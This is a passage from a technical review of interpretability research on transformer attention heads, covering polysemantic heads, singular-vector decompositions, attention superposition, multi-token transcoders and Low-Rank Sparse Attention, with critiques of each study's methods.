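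score(q, k) = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_q)(u_c · w_d)(z_d · x_k)

where v_c and z_d are the directions that query piece c and key piece d read from the stream. The middle bracket depends only on the weights and measures how strongly the two pieces interact.

In a language model with 67 million parameters, one query piece responded to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacted strongly with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", which helped the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". QK diagonalization would need two copies of the query feature to represent this. The query piece also responded to "is" after "she" or "he", but usually had no effect in those cases because neither key piece was active. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the detector for "it" could wrongly attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This detail is useful, but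 the model has only four layers, and matching "is" with "it" is far simpler than anything the answer selection head seems to do.

### Two to six directions, or nearly all of them

Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-one heads can't reproduce every real head. They suggest that most attentional features, the single-purpose units into which researchers hope to divide attention, might instead have a rank between 2 and 6. Researchers have already interpreted features of about that rank. Luger and colleagues also suggest that some features might need a rank close to the full head dimension, which would make them very hard to picture or describe.

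The measurements so far do not settle the matter, partly because they depend on what counts as one feature. Lee and colleagues found one direction for each of the five categories they studied in Llama. The rank is therefore 1 if the feature is "fruit", but at least 5 if the feature is "whichever category the prompt asks for", and it may grow with every category the head can recognise. Their subspace for list order is within the range of the first possibility, while the one for object identity, with nine or ten dimensions, is above it. None of these comes close to the full head dimension, but each describes a property the researchers chose, not everything a head does.

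Narrow tasks can also make the rank look too low. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of their correct-letter heads to three dimensions without losing any performance on questions with the options A to D. Four points need at least three dimensions to be equally far apart, and the keys for the four letters did form a tetrahedron. The same three dimensions worked less well for random letters. They captured only about 65 to 80% of the variation in the queries and keys, and the rest may have mattered for other inputs.

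A fairer test would use ordinary text. Researchers could restrict the answer selection head's QK circuit to its best r pairs of directions, raise r step by step, and measure how closely the resulting attention pattern matched the original. If the match were nearly perfect at r = 6, the first possibility would hold for this head. They would need to compare the patterns after softmax, because a small error in a score can have a large effect on the weights.

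If the head needed nearly all its directions, it might have one high-rank behaviour, or many low-rank ones that together fill the available space. To tell these apart, researchers could sort the passages by the features that drive the head and find the directions each group needs. Separate behaviours should use mostly separate directions, so removing one group's directions should leave attention in the other groups intact. If there is a single high-rank behaviour, the groups' directions should overlap, and a rule learned from some groups should predict where the head attends in the rest. Luger and colleagues want a full description of at least one high-rank feature that holds across ordinary text. They consider the answer selection head a candidate, but say they are far from fully describing it and don't know whether other heads share its function.

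## One head with three unrelated jobs, and how common such heads are

The answer selection head may have one behaviour or many. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a clearer case. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model breaks lines in text of a fixed width, which requires it to keep track of characters although it receives only tokens. One of the early-layer heads involved measures how wide the lines are. When Luger and colleagues looked at this line-width head in HeadVis, they found three behaviours:

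- From a line break, the head attends to the previous line break. Heads in the layer before it count characters, and the line-width head uses their counts to compute the width of the line. Earlier work had studied only this behaviour.
- From the second part of a long word, it often attends to the first part, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- From the last three digits of a year, it attends to the "1" before them, such as from "776" to "1".

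These three behaviours account for most of the passages where the head is strongly active. Luger and colleagues found the head without much searching and expect to find more like it.

### What the clusters show

The attention pattern alone isn't enough to establish that the head has three jobs. The head might turn very different tokens into nearly the same query or key, in which case the three behaviours would be the same computation. Years and split words are the obvious candidates for sharing a computation, because in both cases the head links two pieces of something that the tokenizer has split.

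Luger and colleagues checked this with the same principal component analysis they used on the answer selection head. The line-width head's behaviours formed distinct clusters within the first few components in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. The researchers had coloured the points by fixed rules about the tokens, so the grouping did not depend on the plots. For instance, a point counted as a year if the key was "1" and the query was a three-digit number right after it.

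Such plots can only suggest a hypothesis, and they could easily mislead in an early layer, where the stream still consists largely of the token itself. A line break, a word ending and a three-digit number are very different tokens, so the queries of many heads might separate them. Plotting the same pairs with the queries and keys of neighbouring heads would be a control. If those clusters were just as clean, the separation would reflect the tokens more than anything special about the line-width head. A better, causal test would be to remove the directions that set the year queries apart and see whether attention within years fell while the other two behaviours continued.

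### The years that stop at 1986

QK attribution explained the head's attention on years as expected, with a key-side feature for the token "1" interacting with a query-side feature for the three digits that follow. This suggested that the head would link the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all the same way. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 and not from 1987 onwards.

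Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this. The missing years would not appear among the passages where the head attends strongly, and each attribution explains only one pair of tokens. Spot checks would probably have missed the limit too, because only 13 of the 1,000 years lie beyond it. Someone who tried 20 years at random would have about a 77% chance of choosing none of them. Why the limit falls at 1986 is unknown. Another head may handle recent years, which someone could check by looking for heads that attend from "987" to "1" but not from "776" to "1".

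### Several jobs without superposition

A polysemantic neuron in an MLP is always a sign of superposition, but a polysemantic head need not be. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and a later component reads the first for information about years and the second for information about line breaks. An MLP neuron always writes a multiple of one fixed vector, say (1, 1). If it is active at strength 2 on both years and line breaks, it writes (2, 2) each time, so the later component reads the same values in both cases. Varying the strength doesn't help, because (1, 1) could come from a weak year or a weak line break. The model needs a second neuron, active in only one of the two cases, to distinguish them. The information is then in superposition, because it lies in a combination of neurons.

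A head doesn't have this problem because what it writes depends on the token it attends to. Its W_OV could turn the "1" of a year into (2, 0) and a line break into (0, 2). The later component can now distinguish the two without help from any other head. The QK circuit can keep the jobs apart in the same way:

score(q, k) = (u₁ · x_q)(v₁ · x_k) + (u₂ · x_q)(v₂ · x_k)

Suppose the stream at "776" has 3 units of u₁ and none of u₂, the stream at "1" has 2 units of v₁, and the stream at an earlier line break has only v₂. The score is 6 for "1" and 0 for the line break. A head with 64 dimensions can do several such jobs as long as they need at most 64 directions in total.

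Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head also shares its jobs with other heads. They conclude that a method for decomposing attention must handle both kinds of polysemantic head.

The direct test would be to find weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output. The line-width head should be a fairly easy case because its jobs start from different kinds of token. A three-digit number, a word ending and a line break never occupy the same position, so the jobs rarely compete for attention. While one of the three new heads was active, the other two could attend mostly to an attention sink and write almost nothing. The answer matters in practice because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage doesn't reveal which function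 mattered.

### Splitting a head along its singular vectors

Singular value decomposition offers a ready-made way to divide a head, since it already writes W_QK as a sum of up to 64 rank-one pieces. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried to find out which pieces GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They gave each piece a mask m_i between 0 and 1, so that W_QK became

Σ_i m_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

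and did the same for the OV circuits and the MLPs. They then trained only the masks, to minimise

KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ Σ_i m_i

The first term is zero when the masked model predicts exactly what the original does. The second gets smaller as the mask values approach zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. On the names task, about 9% of the directions were enough to keep the difference in predictions to 0.21, though accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", about 3% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full model.

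Ahmad and colleagues looked closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers in the names task. They gave labels to three of its query-key directions:

| Direction | Mask | Label | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Start of the text | Far higher on the first token than elsewhere |
| 7 | 0.64 | Names versus actions | Names +3.52 on average, verbs such as "went" −4.44 |
| 28 | 0.97 | Prominent names | "Kevin" 5.22 at first mention, 2.07 at the second |

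The labels are plausible but loose. Direction 28 also gave the word "and" between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin". More importantly, the singular vectors seem to have divided one job into steps, whereas the line-width head has three unrelated jobs. A head that looks for a name to copy has to distinguish names from verbs and prefer some names to others, and the first direction may just send spare attention to a sink.

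Most of the evidence that the directions have causal effects comes from OV circuits. Ahmad and colleagues tested sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". They took directions from several heads that promote pronouns and set their strengths to the average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and both reached 100% at five times the strength. The paper's claim of flipping pronouns perfectly therefore depends on amplification. The researchers also added the change directly to the final residual stream, so the test shows what these directions promote but little about how the heads normally use them.

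### When behaviours are not at right angles

Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, while a head's behaviours may not be. Suppose a head has two equally strong behaviours. The first matches a direction a on both the query and key sides, and the second matches a direction b, at 60 degrees to a. Then

W_QK = a aᵀ + b bᵀ

and the singular vectors point along a + b, with a strength of 1.5, and a − b, with a strength of 0.5. The first lies halfway between the two behaviours and the second measures the difference between them. Someone who labelled these directions would describe two mixtures and miss both behaviours. Even at right angles, two equally strong behaviours would not have a unique decomposition.

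Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, set out to provide one. They trained a small artificial model with one attention head that had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The head had to attend whenever the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along those two features.

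They also proved a version of this result. For a single pair of features, training gives a W_QK of rank one whose query-side singular vector points along

Σ_X⁻¹ x

where x is the query feature and Σ_X is the sum of f fᵀ over all the query-side features f. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X has no effect on the direction and the singular vector points exactly along x. If they are bunched together, it points somewhat away from x. Franco and colleagues estimated how bunched the features of GPT-2 are and reproduced similar levels in their artificial model. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

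With several pairs of features, the alignment works only if the features are nearly at right angles to one another. In the artificial model, training penalised interference between features, and the ones the head used gradually became perpendicular to the rest. The most important pair aligned first, then the next. This answers the objection, but only if the features are free to move. In a language model, many heads read the same stream, and an arrangement that suits one head may not suit another. Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time and leave this question open. In their main experiment, they gave the pairs different strengths, which avoids the ambiguity that equal strengths would create.

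The researchers tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular directions should account for where a head attends. For heads in the names circuit of Pythia-160M, the number of directions needed fell during training, and by the end one to four were typically enough. The effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, which rules out a few large singular values as the explanation. The result doesn't show that each direction corresponds to one behaviour, and the researchers did not examine features directly in these models.

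The line-width head would be a good test, because people already know its three behaviours. One could calculate which singular directions produce the score for years, for split words and for line breaks. Finding a separate set of directions for each behaviour would support this way of splitting heads, although someone would still have to sort the directions into groups. If the same directions produced all three scores, the objection would hold for at least one real head.

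### Labelling every singular vector

Once a head has been split into parts, a language model can try to describe each part. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, did this for the top three singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, on the query, key and value sides. As with the ACC++ signals, each description was scored by how well it predicted which other texts activated the direction. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets 0.143.

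In one easily understood result, the second query direction of head 25 in layer 11 was labeled as words for celebrating festivals, with a score of 0.96, and the matching key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events, with a score of 1.00. The head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the second singular value to zero. Other directions in the same head concern location, which a name such as "Halloween head" would leave out. The method can give each head several labels, which is its main attraction for polysemantic heads.

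The scores are weak evidence, as Cho and colleagues say. Other researchers have shown that automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the singular directions scored zero, perhaps because they represent something too abstract to recognise from text. Cho and colleagues also accept that one direction may have several meanings and one feature may need several directions.

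Their choice of the top three directions is another problem. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the directions contributing most to a head's attention were often among those with the smallest singular values. Of the three directions in the table for head 9.6 of GPT-2, number 28 had the highest mask. In an OV circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found a direction that promoted feminine pronouns and had a very large singular value, but its mask was almost zero because it was about equally active for "he" and "she" sentences. Labelling the directions that contribute most on ordinary text would probably show more about what the heads do.

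### How many heads have several jobs?

An early estimate came from GPT-2 Small. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads and judged that at least 90% had several unrelated roles. They had trained one sparse autoencoder on each layer's combined head outputs, so each feature direction was a list of numbers with a slice for every head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k was

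h(i, k) = length of slice k ÷ total length of all the slices

If a feature's slices had lengths of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the first head's share of the feature would be 75%. For each head, the researchers read through the ten features with the highest shares. The features became more abstract towards the middle layers and less abstract again near the last layers.

This method depends on a person deciding when two features are unrelated. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for induction, one for each word the model might repeat, although they all follow the same rule. The answer selection head could look polysemantic in the same way, because it writes whatever it has copied. So the 90% figure may be too high if some apparently unrelated features share a rule nobody has noticed. Examining ten features per head could also miss a rare job, which would make the figure too low.

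Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, took a different approach with the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, mostly according to the position of the attended token. He left out attention sinks, which took about 60% of all attention. The rest divided as follows:

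| Where the attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and those up to 64 tokens back | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Numbers, quotation marks and starts of sentences | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier occurrence (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence, or the token before it | 2.5% |

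The distant function words, such as articles and commas, match none of the twelve operations. Oskin thinks heads use them much like sinks, because copying from them hardly helped predict the model's next token. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. He classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

These figures make it hard to describe most heads with a single phrase such as "previous-token head", but they do not measure how many jobs a head has. Oskin's scheme would classify most of the line-width head's attention within years and split words as attention to the previous token, and would leave out its attention to line breaks, which he treats as sinks. A head with three jobs could therefore look nearly pure, while one that only finds whatever the text has marked as relevant could look diffuse because the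 relevant words lie at many distances.

The choice of categories also affects the result. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads fell almost entirely into the family for nearby text. Attending to content words far back was the largest operation for 490 heads, but that category covers most of a long passage, while "the previous token" covers one position. At the 1,500th token, about 96% of the earlier tokens are at least 65 positions back, so a head with no preference for distant words could still give them a large share of its attention.

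Both counts suggest that heads with one simple job are rare. Neither gives a reliable number of polysemantic heads, because counting them requires grouping each head's behaviour by the rule behind it, which researchers can't yet do automatically. Kadem and Zheng suggest that polysemanticity increases with model size. A fair test would have to apply the same method to models of several sizes.

### A name that failed a second test

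Head 3.0 of GPT-2 Small shows how easily a narrow test can give a head the wrong name, or at least a doubtful one. Researchers know it as a duplicate-token head in the names circuit. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) proposed that this head and three others work like Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, and these false positives become more common as the set grows.

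In sentences with a repeated word, head 3.0 gave the first occurrence about 51 times as much attention as it gave a random earlier word when nothing repeated. It also seemed to fill up like a Bloom filter. As the number of different words in the text rose, its false positives followed the theoretical curve almost exactly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the texts with more different words were also longer. When Balogh fixed every text at 200 tokens, the curve vanished. Head 3.0 gave false positives for 100% of new words, even when the text contained only five different words before them. The ordinary heads he used as controls did the same. He concluded that head 3.0 simply attends to whatever came before, and removed it from his list.

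The new name also has a problem, because a head that attended to all earlier words alike would not give a repeated word 51 times the usual attention. Balogh counted a false positive whenever a new word gave more than a tenth of its attention to the earlier text, but a head must always attend to something. If a head attends to repeats and otherwise falls back on a sink at the start of the text, it could respond strongly to repeats and still produce false positives, if the sink counted as earlier text. Measuring attention to the first token separately would settle this. The three heads that stayed on the list don't seem to serve only repeated words either, since ablating them also affected the model's predictions for new words.

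### Heads that read far back

Long-range heads are even harder to describe, and Luger and colleagues say that researchers have studied them less. One reason is the amount of material to examine. Each head has about 2.1 million pairs of positions on a passage of 2,048 tokens, and about 8.6 billion on one of 131,072. A person can look through the attention pattern of a page, but not that of a whole book. The standard tasks are too short to show what a long-range head does, since a sentence about Mary and John has only about 20 tokens. Earlier heads also have more opportunities to move information between positions in a long text, so the attended word is less likely to explain why a head attended to it.

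Oskin identified 13 heads, all between layers 15 and 22 of Mistral-7B, that consistently helped to predict the next word by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed. In about a tenth of the cases where these heads made a prediction, they were right and matching the longest repeated phrase gave the wrong answer. The occurrence they chose in these cases usually had no preceding word in common with the current text, but it often came from the same scene or concerned the same person. The median distance back to it was only about 70 to 130 tokens, so it was often in the previous paragraph.

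Behaviour may change at much greater distances. When Oskin hid a fact in a long document and asked for it using a word from the fact, Mistral-7B found it about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens back. When the question described the fact without sharing a content word, the model succeeded at least as often from 1,000 tokens back but almost never from 32,000. A head that appears to match meanings on a single page might therefore respond only to exact words in a long document. Oskin did not ablate any heads or check whether the 13 heads retrieve such facts, so the heads responsible for the difference are not yet known.

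Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the viewer now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which should make it easier to look for such heads. Luger and colleagues would like a version for long contexts. They suggest using it to study how instructions at the start of a conversation continue to guide a model many turns later.

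## Behaviours spread across several heads

The line-width head has three unrelated jobs, but a single job may also need several heads, none of which makes sense alone. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer has more attentional features than heads, and many of these features are spread across several heads. If the hypothesis is right, a researcher could describe one head accurately and still miss a behaviour it contributes to. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that a head's attention pattern could mislead the researcher, because it also reflects other behaviours that share the head.

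### How two heads can do three jobs

Elhage and colleagues found that a single head that completes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" mixes up the two endings. A model with two heads could use one for each phrase. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used this limitation, training a small artificial model on phrases of this kind. When more phrases share the same first word than the model has heads, each phrase can't have its own head, so training encourages superposition.

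An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two heads and must complete "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps". Only head 1 attends to "keep" from "in", only head 2 does so from "at", and both do so from "under". Whenever a head attends to "keep", it changes the scores of the three possible words by the same amounts:

| | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|
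| **Head 1** | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Head 2** | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| **Both heads together** | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The correct word scores highest in all three cases, although neither head promotes "wraps" more than the other words. Someone who studied head 1 alone would call it a head for "keep in mind" and might dismiss its attention from "under" as noise.

The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a more general model from January 2024. The researchers made five attention heads with highly sparse, random attention patterns and OV circuits, acting on a residual stream filled with random numbers. They applied the heads, set any negative results to zero, and trained a model with fewer heads to produce the same output. According to He and colleagues, two heads held all five original heads in superposition. The geometry strongly resembled what researchers had seen when they forced ordinary features into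 too few dimensions.

So attention superposition is possible, at least when each behaviour is active only occasionally. The experiment can't show that language models use it, because the researchers built the five units into the task.

### A wider layer that stalled

Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models. They first tried to solve the whole problem at once with an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same output from the same input. If the new heads were simple enough, each could represent one attentional feature.

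The difficulty was to define "simple". A limit of one direction per head would break induction into pieces, while no limit would let one head keep several unrelated jobs. The researchers found a penalty that, in theory, avoids both problems. It uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and therefore grows with both the number and the strength of its directions:

penalty for one head = (nuclear norm of W_QK × nuclear norm of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

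Suppose β is 0.75 and a head has four unrelated jobs, each using one query-key pair and one output direction of strength 1. Both norms are 4, so the penalty is 16^0.75 = 8. Four separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total, so the penalty pushes training towards splitting the head.

Suppose instead that the head does induction. It recognises four kinds of match and can copy four kinds of information after any of them. The norms are again 4 and the penalty is 8. Splitting the head into rank-one heads would take one for every combination of match and content, or 16 heads with a total penalty of 16. Training with this penalty therefore favours keeping the head whole.

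The layer learned some heads for specific phrases and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues think poor training was the most likely cause. They struggled to run large numbers of heads efficiently, had many possible versions of the loss, and had no clear measure for comparing results. They still believe the approach could probably work, though not easily. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether real attention layers divide into units of this kind.

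### Features that can use several heads

The team then turned to smaller experiments, each of which left part of the problem aside. The multi-token transcoder leaves out how attention patterns form. It takes the original heads' patterns as given and lets each feature combine them:

output(q) = Σ_i d_i Σ_k [Σ_h m_ih A_h(q, k)] f_i(k)

Here f_i(k) is how active feature i is at position k, d_i is the direction it writes, and the mixing weight m_ih is how much it uses the attention pattern of head h. Suppose a feature uses two heads with mixing weights of 0.5 each, and these heads put weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on a word. The feature's attention to that word is then 0.6, so an activation of 10 there contributes 6 at the position attending to it. Mixing weights can also be negative. The researchers added a pattern in which every position attends only to itself, so that a feature could also compute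 within a single position, as an MLP does.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising text, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first break in a repeating pattern of code. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. The researchers don't know what these are for, but compare them to edge detectors in vision, which respond to changes between neighbouring parts of an image.

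To test for superposition, they trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. If every feature naturally belonged to one head, this restriction would make little difference. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0) to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between words with no apparent connection. The researchers treated these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

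The higher L0 may have another explanation, however. Suppose two heads attend to the previous token and copy different information from it. One feature that mixes the heads can describe both contributions, while the restricted version needs two features. L0 doubles even though each head is easy to understand alone. The experiment therefore shows that heads often work together, but it doesn't show that they are uninterpretable individually. The worse-looking features are more direct evidence of that, because they suggest that some behaviours have no clean pattern in any single head, but the features were judged by eye.

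### Are "where" and "what" separate?

A head has separate circuits for where information moves and what information moves, but the model may use them in fixed combinations. Jermyn and colleagues asked whether the two are coupled. If they are, a method should learn both together; otherwise, researchers could find features first and then work out how heads move them.

The researchers first compared the transcoder's features with ordinary SAE features. For each feature in a given text, they used the single head that moved it most. The transcoder's features looked slightly cleaner, but the researchers considered this only weak evidence of coupling.

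In the second comparison, an autoencoder chose the features without regard to attention, and a separate decoder then had to move each one through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder that learned both parts together. Many attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings. At very low L0, where the error was high, the autoencoder version did somewhat better than the single-head transcoder. At higher L0, it did about as well or substantially worse.

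Together, the two comparisons make coupling likely. This matters for QK attribution because its features come from an autoencoder that was not trained to predict what heads would move. Those features may divide the text's properties differently than the heads do, even if people find them easy to name.

### One behaviour in two layers

Behaviours may also be spread across heads in different layers. To investigate this, Jermyn and colleagues used value SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the joined value vectors of several heads. They trained one on layer 4 of the 18-layer model, one on layer 10, and a third on both together, choosing these layers because they had the clearest induction heads.

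The joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined to reach the same normalised error, and its normalised error was about 0.3 lower at the same L0. The researchers called this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers.

The saving is about what we would expect if most features of layer 4 had a counterpart in layer 10, so that one joint feature could replace two. But that could happen even if the heads don't carry out a shared computation. Information written early in the residual stream often stays there, so heads in both layers may copy the same fact for use in different computations. A stronger test would be to ablate one layer's part of a joint feature, then the other's, then both. If the two parts carry out one computation, ablating both should have an effect that the separate ablations don't predict.

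### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

The transcoder can't explain why a feature attends anywhere, because it inherits its attention patterns. He and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS team, built a replacement layer that learns its own. They call it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each unit in it resembles an attention head, but reads only one direction from the attended word and writes only one direction:

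z(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) (w_v · x_k)

output(q) = z(q) w_o

The number z is the unit's activation. It is a sum over positions, so a researcher can see how much each earlier word contributed. At every position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest activations.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
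| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |

The last row reflects a compromise. A full QK circuit for each of 6,000 units would require very many parameters, so in Pythia every 64 units share one. He et al. also tried circuits with fewer than 64 dimensions, with fewer units sharing each circuit to keep the total number of parameters fixed. Performance still dropped sharply. This is evidence that the QK side of attention often needs many directions, even after the OV side has been reduced to one.

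The researchers trained Lorsa only to predict the original layer's output, using text sampled from 800 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama. In one comparison, Lorsa left about 11.3% of the variation in that output unexplained, or 12.4% when its units had to use the original heads' QK circuits. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something the original circuits do not contain. If so, some units may attend in ways that no original head does, which would make them less reliable as a description of the model.

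### What the units do

Many of Lorsa's units are narrower versions of known heads. In Pythia, one unit performs induction only for the word "you", another for last names and a third for abbreviations. Others predict the next number in a sequence, suppress the repetition of a name, or attend to the start of the text as a sink. As a test of how interpretable the units were, a language model tried to describe them and then predict their behaviour. In 24 comparisons with SAE features, Lorsa scored higher six times and lower three times, with no clear difference in the other 15.

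The arithmetic units in Llama are a more surprising find. When the prompt is "36+62=", six units bring information about the two numbers to the equals sign:

| Number | First unit responds to | Second unit responds to | Third unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | Last digit 2 |

None of these units identifies a number on its own, but each group of three leaves only one possibility. The example also shows that a unit can be easy to describe and still contribute only part of an answer.

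In the same model, He and colleagues found units that attend from every later word in a sentence back to keywords on one topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or medication instructions. They call these units thematic anchors and suggest that the units keep the model's predictions on topic, but they had not yet tested this.

### How many units use several heads?

For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues calculated how much of its output came from each original head. They found the smallest number of heads that together supplied more than 90% of that output. Roughly half of the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more.

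The paper's main text says about 25% of units spread over several heads, but the count in its appendix adds up to about half. The 25% figure would be correct only for units that need three or more heads. Both figures depend on the threshold, which is the share of a unit's output that the counted heads must supply. A unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as using two heads at a 90% threshold, but one head at 80%.

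The count can miss that heads sharing a unit do the same job. The unit for repeating "you" comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, but both perform induction, and a researcher could have discovered that by studying either one. He et al. offer two further signs of superposition: some heads have several unrelated functions, and most heads have attention patterns that nobody can interpret. The first doesn't require superposition, since a polysemantic head can keep its functions separate without relying on other heads. The second may only mean that researchers have not yet found the right description.

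### Why does induction stay in single heads?

He et al. also ask why induction is mostly implemented by single heads, while other behaviours are spread across several. They compare this with MLPs, in which some features line up with individual neurons and others don't. In Pythia-160M, they measured how much each head contributed to induction through paths that did not pass through other heads. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, and the next highest, head 4.6, scored 0.89. The even split of the "you" unit does not fit easily with this result, but perhaps both heads write "you" about equally while head 5.0 matters far more for induction in general.

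A theory of why models need many heads makes the question more puzzling. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies how many relations between words one attention layer can store. A relation is a pair in which the first word should attend to the second whenever both are present. Adler proves that the total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the head dimension, must grow roughly as

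number of relations ÷ dimension of the residual stream

apart from logarithmic factors. Storing twice as many relations therefore takes about twice the key dimension.

Dividing this total among several small heads causes less interference than giving it all to one large head. The residual stream holds words in superposition, so the relations within a head interfere with one another, and each small head stores fewer relations. This advantage remains when every word has only one correct target, so it doesn't depend on attending to several things at once. Adler adds that storing an important relation in more than one head could reduce noise further.

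On this theory, induction should benefit from several heads because it covers thousands of words. But literal induction may fit in one head because it follows the same rule for every word, whereas Adler's relations can be arbitrary pairs. Different words already have nearly perpendicular vectors, so a head can compare words for identity without storing a separate relation for each. However, in a single-layer transformer that Adler trained on a retrieval task resembling induction, several small heads still had an advantage. Comparing literal induction with a task that pairs words arbitrarily, in the same model, could show whether the shared rule reduces the need for several heads.

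### Why copying becomes hundreds of units

In Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and the SAEs on attention outputs, each learned unit writes a single direction. Luger and colleagues explain that this could in principle separate the jobs of a polysemantic head, because the jobs write to different directions. It could also let one unit capture a behaviour spread over several heads, because their contributions add up to one direction.

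The drawback appears when a behaviour writes many directions. A head that copies words has an OV circuit of roughly the form

W_OV = Σ_X say(X) Xᵀ

with one term for every word X. A unit with one output direction can represent only one of these terms, so copying becomes a unit for "you", another for "ve", and so on. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" face the same problem. A list of 500 units doesn't contain the rule that links them, so it can't predict what the model will do with the next word. The penalty that Jermyn and colleagues designed for their replacement layer would have kept such a behaviour together.

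Splitting also makes the share of units that use several heads a poor guide to the share of behaviours that do. Suppose induction is spread across two heads in one layer of Pythia, and Lorsa divides it into 500 units. Those units would make up about 8% of the layer's 6,000, although they all come from one behaviour.

Researchers can partly undo the splitting by grouping units that attend in the same way. Jermyn and colleagues sorted their transcoder features by mixing weights and found clusters for induction, for predicting punctuation such as closing brackets, and for a word's place in its sentence. Features in one cluster share an attention pattern, so they must differ in what they move. The size of a cluster therefore roughly indicates how many output directions a behaviour needs.

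The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, however many clusters they asked for. They had expected many small clusters, for simple associations between words, and a few large ones, for copying, but found no gap between the two kinds. A value SAE covering two layers gave a similar result. Attention behaviours may therefore range continuously from those that move one piece of information to those that copy large parts of the stream. But dictionaries tend to give more features to common behaviours, which makes their clusters larger, so the curve may partly reflect how often each behaviour occurs in the training text.

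### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues used to find the detector for "it is", needs no replacement layer. It writes each of the model's own weight matrices, W, as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + remainder

Piece c reads from direction v_c and writes to direction u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions, unlike singular vectors, need not be perpendicular.

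A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a number

m = g + (1 − g) r

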